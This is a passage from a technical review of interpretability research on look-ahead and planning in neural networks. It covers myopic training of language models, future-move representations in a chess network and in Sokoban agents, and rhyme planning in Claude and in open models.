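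The training data would not have been enough to train the larger models from scratch, so the myopic versions started with features that ordinary training had already shaped for later use. Some of those features may have survived the myopic training, which would make the measured gap between the myopic and ordinary models too small. But a large model whose later layers depend heavily on such features may need more training to adapt to losing them, which would make the gap too large. The trend is reasonable evidence that larger Pythia models rely more on preparation, but it doesn't show how well they would have done if they had never learned to prepare.

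### Multiplication and filler tokens

Computing for later positions may rarely help with web text, but it often helps with multiplication, because most digits of a product depend on several digits of both numbers and on carries from earlier columns. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote each number with its last digit first and padded it with zeros, so 73 might become "3 7 0 0".

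The ordinary and myopic models both got almost every product right when either number had at most three digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit number, the ordinary model scored 99% and the myopic model 26%.

This scoring exaggerates the contrast with web text, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model with an 89% chance of getting each of twelve digits right would score about 25%. Even so, the ordinary model made almost no mistakes on products that the myopic model usually got wrong.

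Wu and colleagues suspected that the ordinary model was doing some of the multiplication at the zeros, since predicting that one zero will follow another is easy and leaves the layers at those positions with spare capacity. They trained new models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros improved the ordinary model, which got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right at the longer length. The myopic model's score on these products fell from 39% at the shorter length to 5% at the longer one.

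A myopic model has no incentive to compute anything at a zero except the next zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input also makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, which would explain why the extra zeros made the myopic model worse instead of having no effect. The ordinary model's improvement is what one would expect if it uses the zeros for intermediate steps of the multiplication, but they did not look inside the model to see what it computes there.

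### A larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap in natural language. They trained small transformers on 64-token passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten random seeds, the ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic models 3.29. This gap of 0.76 means that the myopic models gave the correct token, on geometric average, less than half the probability that the ordinary models gave it.

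To find out what the myopic models lacked, Rofin and colleagues trained probes for common parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and for grammatical relations between words. The probes worked about equally well on myopic and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the immediate next-token loss also contributed more to these features than later losses did, at every layer. Models therefore don't seem to need pre-caching for simple syntax.

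A token's position in the original story, by contrast, was a feature that depended more on later losses than on the immediate one in the middle two of the four layers. Each passage started at a random point, so a model had to infer from the words whether it was near the beginning or the end of the story. The influence of later losses appeared only partway through training. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. But they measured next-token loss, and a rough estimate of how far the story has progressed can hardly account for a gap of 0.76, so most of what the myopic models were missing remains unidentified.

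The gap is about six times the gap Wu and colleagues found, and several differences between the experiments could contribute. The TinyStories networks had 4 layers instead of 12 and vectors of 128 entries instead of 768, so later positions had less capacity to make up for missing preparation. Small size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though, because among the Pythia models the gap was larger in larger models. Rofin and colleagues also trained for only 1,000 steps, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-2. If myopic models learn more slowly, longer training might have narrowed the gap. The stories may also depend more on earlier sentences than web passages do.

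The two papers also describe blocking the gradient at different points. The model computes the key and value at position $j$ by multiplying the residual stream $r_j$ by weight matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. Writing $\text{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, the keys in the two methods are

$$\text{Wu and colleagues: } k_j = W_K\,\text{sg}(r_j) \qquad\qquad \text{Rofin and colleagues: } k_j = \text{sg}(W_K\,r_j)$$

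and the values follow the same pattern. In both methods, a later loss cannot change what position $j$ computes in its residual stream. In Wu and colleagues' version, it can still train $W_K$ and $W_V$, so the model can learn how to extract useful information from activations that it didn't shape for that purpose. In the version that Rofin and colleagues describe, it can't train these matrices on earlier positions at all. They learn only from each position's attention to itself, and the model then uses them to read the past as well.

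Which version is right depends on whether the key and value weights count as part of the later position, which reads the keys and values, or the earlier one, where the model computes them. Wu and colleagues explicitly choose the later position. Under the other choice, the gap also includes breadcrumbs that the myopic model never learned to use. For instance, a myopic model might represent the name of a story's heroine because it helps predict the next token, but fail to learn value weights that pass the name on to later positions.

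We should therefore expect the second method to produce a larger gap, though neither paper compares the two on the same model. Rofin and colleagues present their method as the one that Wu and colleagues proposed, so their code may follow the original method more closely than their description does. Until someone compares the two methods directly, 0.12 is the cleaner estimate of what pre-caching contributes, but only for one small model and short passages of web text.

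### Features in Gemma 2 that matter later

Retraining a large model to measure its myopia gap is expensive. Rofin and colleagues instead examined individual features in a finished model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. They ablated a feature $w$ at position $i$ and measured how much each later prediction changed. Let $d_j$ be the change in the model's prediction of the token at position $j$, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Then

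$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

$Q$ is the feature's total effect on the tokens after the next one, divided by its effect on the next token. A feature with $Q = 1$ affects those later tokens combined as much as it affects the next token.

Because $Q(w)$ leaves out circuit sharing, it is a better guide to how the trained model uses a feature than to where the feature came from.

They applied this to the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 15. For each feature, they collected texts that activate it strongly, ablated it where it was most active and tracked the predictions over a ten-token window. They discarded features whose ablation had little effect on any of these predictions, which left 14,565. The discarded 11% could include speculative features that didn't become useful within ten tokens.

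The features with the most extreme values of $Q$ mostly related to code or the formal structure of text. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest value, about 13,700. Others near the top responded to control flow, function calls and software licences. A feature for web code that refers to scripts and stylesheets had the lowest value, 0.002, and one for the article "An" was also very low, at 0.011. Among all the features, those that a language model classified as related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure had a wider spread of $Q$ than the rest.

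Rofin and colleagues take this to mean that formal text requires more pre-caching. For example, when a class definition opens, the model has to keep track of a structure that may not close for many lines. Steering Gemma with high-$Q$ features also made it write more code and punctuation, which supports the link with formal text.

A very high ratio can also come from a tiny denominator. If ablating a feature changes the later predictions by only 0.1 in total and the next prediction by 0.00001, its $Q$ is 10,000. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain given what precedes them, such as the bracket after a function's name, and ablating one feature may hardly affect such a prediction. So some of the highest values might reflect an easy next token rather than unusually important preparation. Comparing the numerators alone would help to separate these explanations.

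### Preparation that an average can miss

Rofin and colleagues also asked whether features with a high $Q$ make future tokens decodable. Using text from the Pile, they trained linear maps from the residual stream to tokens up to five places ahead, then measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the directions these maps relied on most. Features with a high $Q$ tended to line up less closely at every distance.

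Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They attribute look-ahead in language models to different positions needing similar features, not to implicit planning. Their claim about shared features fits the other evidence on short-range look-ahead. If a linear map can predict the token three places ahead, it probably relies mostly on features that also help predict the next token.

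Ruling out planning is harder, partly because a prepared feature may not identify any future token. The stored sines in the sine task don't, and neither does an induction head's record of the preceding token. A linear map from one position to a future token would probably make little use of such features, even if later predictions depended on them heavily. So a model could do a good deal of pre-caching and still show a negative correlation.

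Averaging over general text can also hide preparation that matters at only a few tokens. Suppose that preparation lowers the loss by 2 at one token in a thousand, making the correct token about seven times as likely there. The average loss would fall by only 0.002, one sixtieth of the myopia gap that Wu and colleagues measured. A linear map trained on the same text would improve similarly little by using the prepared feature. Couplets are rare in the Pile, so a model could prepare a rhyme at every line break where one was needed without noticeably affecting the correlation.

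Training may still act on a benefit that small, because a rare example can produce a large gradient. Language models also learn many facts that matter just as rarely. In the sine task, the network learned to prepare for the sum even when only one position in a hundred required it.

The averages put an upper limit on how much preparation can help predict ordinary text, at least in small models, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular task. If Wu and colleagues had mixed a few multiplication problems into their web text, the myopic model could have failed most of the hard ones with almost no change in its average loss.

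## Do game-playing networks compute future moves?

On hard chess puzzles, a strong chess network represents its follow-up move as well as the move it has to choose, and its choice depends on that representation. Agents that learned the puzzle game Sokoban represent whole routes, some of them dozens of steps long. Games are useful for testing whether networks compute future moves, because a hard puzzle often has one best continuation, which researchers can compare with what they find inside the network.

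### One move per forward pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network still plays well without search. A bot using a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

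The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is a position with its own residual stream, and attention runs in both directions, so no square comes before another. Given a board, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. A move's score depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square).

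Unlike a language model, which can store features for later tokens, Leela keeps nothing from one board to the next, so training could not have rewarded it for pre-caching. If Leela represents a future move, it does so because this helps it choose the current one, much as look-ahead helps a language model choose between "a" and "an". Studying Leela can therefore teach us about look-ahead, but not about pre-caching.

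Leela's training favors looking ahead. Its developers trained the network to reproduce the move preferences that an earlier version computed using tree search. Those preferences depend on how the game could continue, and the network has to approximate them in one pass.

### Hard puzzles and altered boards

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's follow-up. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't see the rook move.

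"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three moves. To find puzzles that shallow rules of thumb would not solve, the study used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. It discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player needed to find, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was reasonably forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

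Activation patching needs a second board that resembles the first but has a different best move. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10%, and discarded those that also greatly reduced the weak network's probability for it. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weak network's output least. The change to the board therefore matters for a reason that Leela detects and the weak network mostly misses.

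### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the vector at one square and one layer with the vector from the altered board. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives that move.

In early layers, patching had the largest effect at the altered square, the only place where the two boards differ. In late layers, it had the largest effect at the first move's target square, which feeds directly into that move's score. In between, the third move's target square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than these three. It averaged 0.55, which would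 reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

Information at the third move's square has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice, and one attention head seems to carry much of it. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 attention weights ran from the first move's target square to the third move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

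Other heads may help compute the effects of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 heads attend along the paths of particular pieces (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still consider the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

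They also trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move will land on square $y$. Leaving out a bias term, this is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \frac{\exp\left((U h_y)^{\top} (V h_{t_1})\right)}{\sum_{z} \exp\left((U h_z)^{\top} (V h_{t_1})\right)}$$

where $h_y$ is the residual stream at square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The formula copies the way an attention head matches queries with keys. The probe found the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, managed 15%.

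The comparison with the random network shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. It doesn't show how easily another trained network could predict the third move. The choice of puzzles partly addresses this, because the weak network gave that move a probability of at most 10% even when it was the next move to play.

The third move is decodable, and Leela uses information stored on its target square. It is less clear whether this is a plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, it resembles backward planning because a later move influences an earlier one. But the representation can't cause Leela to play the third move later, since Leela will have discarded it by then. Leela might also detect, without working through the moves in order, that a rook on h4 would be deadly. The piece heads suggest that Leela computes at least some consequences of the third move, though Jenner and colleagues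 do not claim to know the full algorithm.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's third and fourth turns. The results depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, usually capturing the piece Leela just moved, and Leela's next move lands on a different square. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent replies on a different square from Leela's first move, and Leela's next move captures the piece that the opponent just moved.

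Patching the third move's square had the strongest effect in puzzles labelled 112, a weaker effect in 123 and the weakest in 122. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect in 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. The last three digits of these labels follow the patterns 112, 123 and 122, so the order is the same for both moves. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's. Cruz concludes that the network probably handles the third and fifth moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to the pattern of squares more than to how far ahead the move is.

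The evidence for the seventh move is weak. In the puzzles for which Cruz reports probe results, the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching had a small effect. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

Cruz's probes could find the squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of Leela's own moves. This could mean that Leela represents the replies without using them. Jenner and colleagues, who found the same for the second move, suggest another explanation. The experiment measures whether Leela still favors the correct first move, and hiding the opponent's best reply should not make Leela favor that move less.

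Cruz also looked for evidence that Leela computes alternative lines. Of four million Lichess puzzles, Cruz kept the 609 in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted how both lines would continue with high confidence, and in which neither line could lead to an early checkmate. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that Leela computes both lines in the same pass. It doesn't show that Leela compares them, because the move probabilities add up to one, so making one move less likely automatically makes the other more likely.

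Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replaced both the MLPs and the attention of a newer Leela network with sparse versions and looked for the 100 features that most influenced each candidate move. For the two most likely moves, only 7% of the combined set of features was shared, compared with 0.17% for features picked at random. Leela therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, although these features need not involve look-ahead.

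### A correct move that the final layer discards

Leela sometimes finds the winning move partway through the network but then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) discovered this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* using a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This shows which move Leela would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

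These early choices are weak but far from random. In a tournament between the layers, the choices after the first layer were rated 609. The rating rose to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solves. They included a forgotten puzzle only if Leela found the rest of the winning line after the correct first move was played.

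Leela has so many layers that one of them could rank the correct move first by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. They could do this because Leela still gives the correct move some probability, which an intervention can lower.

The results closely resembled those on solved puzzles, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that single weight cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

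In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead after the last attention layer, so the final MLP must have changed the choice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. They also measured how each layer's preferred moves would affect Leela's king safety and the threats on both sides, and found that later layers increasingly favoured safety.

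To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, they steered the network's activations just before the last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved. With steering, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering therefore does more than uncover solutions the network already had, and Leela may have solved some of the 71.7% because steering made its play more aggressive in general.

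To check whether training had taught Leela to play the safe move on these boards, Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that supplies its training targets. The search placed 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average, and in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles the second-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final layer was. The final layer does help on solved puzzles. It seems to apply a preference that usually improves the choice but fails in positions that call for a sacrifice.

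Lin and colleagues found a similar mistake in the newer network. On a board with a checkmate available in one move, Leela gave the mating move 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. When they removed one early feature that detects Leela's own pawn on g2, the mating move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to the network overweighting defence. This is a single board, but it is another example of a network giving too little weight to a winning attack.

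Look-ahead therefore still affects Leela's output in the forgotten puzzles, because removing part of it makes the correct move even less likely. But it doesn't determine which move Leela plays. Leela plays the wrong move with or without the look-ahead, so an experiment that recorded only the chosen move would often miss the effect, which is visible in the log odds.

### Plans that last from one step to the next

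In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until every box stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, a 2019 paper by Guez and colleagues, introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), an agent that learned to play the game well from rewards alone, with no built-in planner or model of how moves change the board.

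DRC runs three layers three times before each action. It keeps a vector for every square of the grid and carries these vectors from one step of the game to the next, so unlike Leela, it can work out a route and use it later. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) suggests that carrying work forward reduces how much the network has to compute at each step. Sokoban agents with this kind of memory did best with two to four layers per step, while agents without it benefited from more.

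In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on each square of the board. One predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction, and another predicted how the agent would next step onto it. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the visible board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first steps of a level, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

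To see whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for a move into the long route at one other square. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

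Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on standard hard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. When they used it to redirect a box, the box went the chosen way 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. When they imposed a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the agent usually made a better one.

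The probe for the agent's own movements predicted them fairly well but was much less effective at changing them, succeeding in only 20.7% of cases even by the more generous measure. The agent seemed to represent this information but hardly use it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found individual entries of the vectors, called channels, that directly represent future movements. Changing the channels for the agent's movements succeeded 53.2% of the time. The earlier probe did worse partly because it mixed these channels with others that were merely correlated with them. Even 53.2% may understate how much the agent relies on these channels, because they affect its action only when it isn't pushing a box.

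The researchers also tested directly whether the agent uses information it stored earlier. In the 59 channels that represent paths, they erased the values carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The agent then solved 57.6% fewer levels because it could not redo the earlier work in time. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered its success by 10.5%.

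Some channels store a move until it is due. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A long-term channel represents the downward push well before it happens, while a short-term channel represents the push to the right. Once the first box has passed, the representation of the downward push moves into its own short-term channel. This is much closer to pre-caching than anything in Leela. None of the interventions can show that the long-term channel developed for this purpose during training, but it is hard to think of another use for it.

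### What extra thinking time does

If the agent constructs a plan, that plan should improve when the agent has more time before its first action. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, and the routes they decoded became steadily more accurate. In checkpoints from early training, extra time helped the agent only once its activations represented future movements well.

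Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that giving the agent six extra steps of computation before its first move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In the levels it could solve only with this extra computation, the agent tended to push the first box about four steps too early when it didn't have it. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments when it wasn't circling. Giving it six steps of computation at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so it seems to have learned to circle when it needs more time to compute.

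The agent's plans improve with more time, but the 2024 study found no clear evidence that it searches, meaning that it generates several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. The later study of path channels found a more limited process in a level with two equally good routes. The channels represented both routes at first, and then the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because they link a box to a target sooner, and it does not appear to calculate the length of each one.

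The same study traced this process to the network's weights, which extend routes from both ends. This confirms what Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures of the decoded plans. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents the trained Sokoban network without the paper's findings. The agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings on average, and did best on those that came from probes. They missed that the network plans from both ends, which suggests that this is harder to discover.

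### How far the chess results generalise

Jenner and colleagues started with puzzles that have a single winning move, which many boards in an ordinary game don't have. They tested about 2.5% of these puzzles, then chose alterations that affected Leela strongly and the weak network little. The fall of 1.88 in log odds and the probe's accuracy of 92% were therefore measured on boards where look-ahead was especially likely to matter.

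This selection doesn't explain why the third move's square stood out from the others on the same board. The filters did not depend on which square mattered, and Jenner and colleagues did not adjust them in response to the interpretability results. Their evidence that Leela can look ahead is therefore strong, but it doesn't show how often Leela does so in a normal game. Many boards allow several reasonable replies, so there may be no single third move for a probe to predict.

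In the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square 83% of the time, compared with 47% before filtering, mainly because Leela often sacrifices a piece that the opponent then captures. The effects were generally much weaker in the 17% where the moves land on different squares, and the crucial weight in L12H12 mattered less there than the head's other weights combined. An average over all the selected puzzles therefore mostly describes what Leela does with sacrifices.

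The Sokoban findings depend less on picking unusual levels, but Sokoban is itself an unusual task. Researchers chose it because players who don't plan do badly at it. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Averaging over web text can hide a language model's rare preparation for later tokens, while testing a game-playing network on hard puzzles can make a rare computation look routine. Rhyming couplets are also a selected case, because knowing how a line will end helps a writer more clearly there than in most other kinds of text.

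## Is a rhyme chosen before the line is written?

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyming word at the line break, before it writes the line that the word will end. Most of the open models that researchers have tested seem to look back at the first line for the sound they have to match, and there is little sign that they choose a word in advance. Two Gemma models fall in between, because they copy the rhyme to the line break and then use the copy.

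### Two ways to end a couplet

Lindsey and colleagues compare two ways the model could end the carrot couplet. It could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, picking "rabbit" at the line break and writing a line that leads to it. They expected to find improvisation, and Anthropic reports the same initial guess in a plain-language account of the work.

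The first line fixes the sound of the rhyme, so the model only has to remember it or look it up. The model still has to choose a word with that sound, since "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it". It could therefore hold the sound at the line break but choose the word only when it reaches the end of the next line. Most experiments on open models change the sound, for instance from words like "sing" to words like "light", so they are better at showing where a model stores the sound than when it chooses a word.

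### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues built a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Haiku and drew an attribution graph backwards from the word "rabbit". Important parts of the graph are at the line break. Features active at the end of "grab it" activate features for rhyming with "it", which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then feed into another group of features that are active just before the last word and make the model output "rabbit".

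The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Haiku, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. With the "rabbit" features suppressed at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line in "habit" instead. Adding features for other words or rhyme sounds also strongly affected the last word.

They then intervened at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the added feature simply made Haiku more likely to output "green", it should have worked best immediately before the last word.

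In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added feature can override the rhyme as well as determine which rhyming word Haiku uses. In another printed example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may sometimes influence the subject of the line more than its exact last word.

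The 70% measures how often Haiku ends a line with an added word, not how often it plans. A better guide to how often it plans is the share of poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words, which was only about half of those they investigated. Haiku may improvise in the other half, or the transcoder may lack features for the words it plans. They also report that their graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their case studies from these successes. Their evidence that Haiku can choose a word at the line break is good, but it doesn't establish how often Haiku does so.

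In 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written explanation, and reported that a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, also plans to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit". Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the explanation at the line break also mentioned "habit" as a fallback. However, Anthropic had published the couplet in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. A model that had memorized the second line could represent "rabbit" at the line break without looking for a rhyme, so a new couplet would be a better test.

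### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the Haiku experiment, because neither the model nor its transcoder is public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They applied it to 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they took the average residual stream $\bar r$ over 85 first lines from each family, at one layer and one position, and calculated

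$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar r_B - \bar r_A)$$

They added this vector to a new first line from family $A$, at the same layer and position, then let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

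Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information about the rhyme reaches the second line from the last word without passing through the line break.

A sparse autoencoder for Gemma2 9B provides evidence that doesn't involve steering. One of its features responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also systematically active at the line break after the first line, where a rhyme is still due, but not at the one after the second. Both line breaks follow a word with the same sound, so the feature should have been active at both if the model were only carrying the sound over from the preceding word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words themselves but not to the line break,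 which fits the failure of steering there.

This suggests that the Gemma feature isn't just a by-product of running the same weights at every position, but it doesn't show whether training rewarded the feature for its use at later positions.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui compared the information that probes can decode at the line break with the information the models use there. They tested fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

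Their probes predicted the last word of the second line from the activations at either the line break or the first word the model wrote after it. In the largest model of each family, the line break was clearly more informative. The difference grew with model size, for example from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

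Ma and Rui then used activation patching on five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ends "She felt a sudden sense of fright," in one prompt and "She felt a sudden sense of fear," in the other. They patched the vector at one position from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and checked whether the second line then rhymed with "fear". After patching, one second line ended "and hoped that someone would appear".

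These are the shares of lines that took on the new rhyme when they replaced the vectors at one position in all layers:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break had almost no effect in the other ten models either. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but the second line seems to depend on the last word of the first line. The rhyme sound may be present at the line break only because attention there reads the word before it.

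Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. In the early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme, but this loses most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. Patching the line break is most effective at layer 33, where it produces the new rhyme in 63% of lines.

That figure is rough because it comes from only five prompt pairs, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But steering gave the same pattern in a larger test with ten rhyme families. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. In the Qwen and Llama models, steering at the line break had no noticeable effect at any layer.

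Attention has to carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break, so Ma and Rui looked for the heads that do this. They ranked heads by how strongly the line break attends to the last word and replaced the outputs of the top few. Replacing up to three had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

Those outputs could include information from elsewhere in the text. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui transferred only the change in each head's output that came from patching the last word. The same five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, moved the rhyme in 57% of lines. This was about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLPs at the line break.

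Ma and Rui acknowledge that the model might use the rhyme at the line break only when an experimenter puts a different one there. The simultaneous decline in the effect of patching the first line's last word makes this less likely. If the second line normally took its rhyme from that word in the upper layers, patching the word after layer 30 should still have worked, as it did in Qwen and Llama.

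The line break isn't essential, though. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to just the line break or just the last word, but it rhymed poorly when they blocked both. Perhaps the heads that usually attend to the line break attend to the last word when the line break is unavailable. Maar and colleagues did find two heads in Gemma2 9B that attend to both positions and to no others.

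### How Qwen3 finds the rhyme

Qwen3 models appear to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders and attribution graphs to study versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones share a recognisable circuit.

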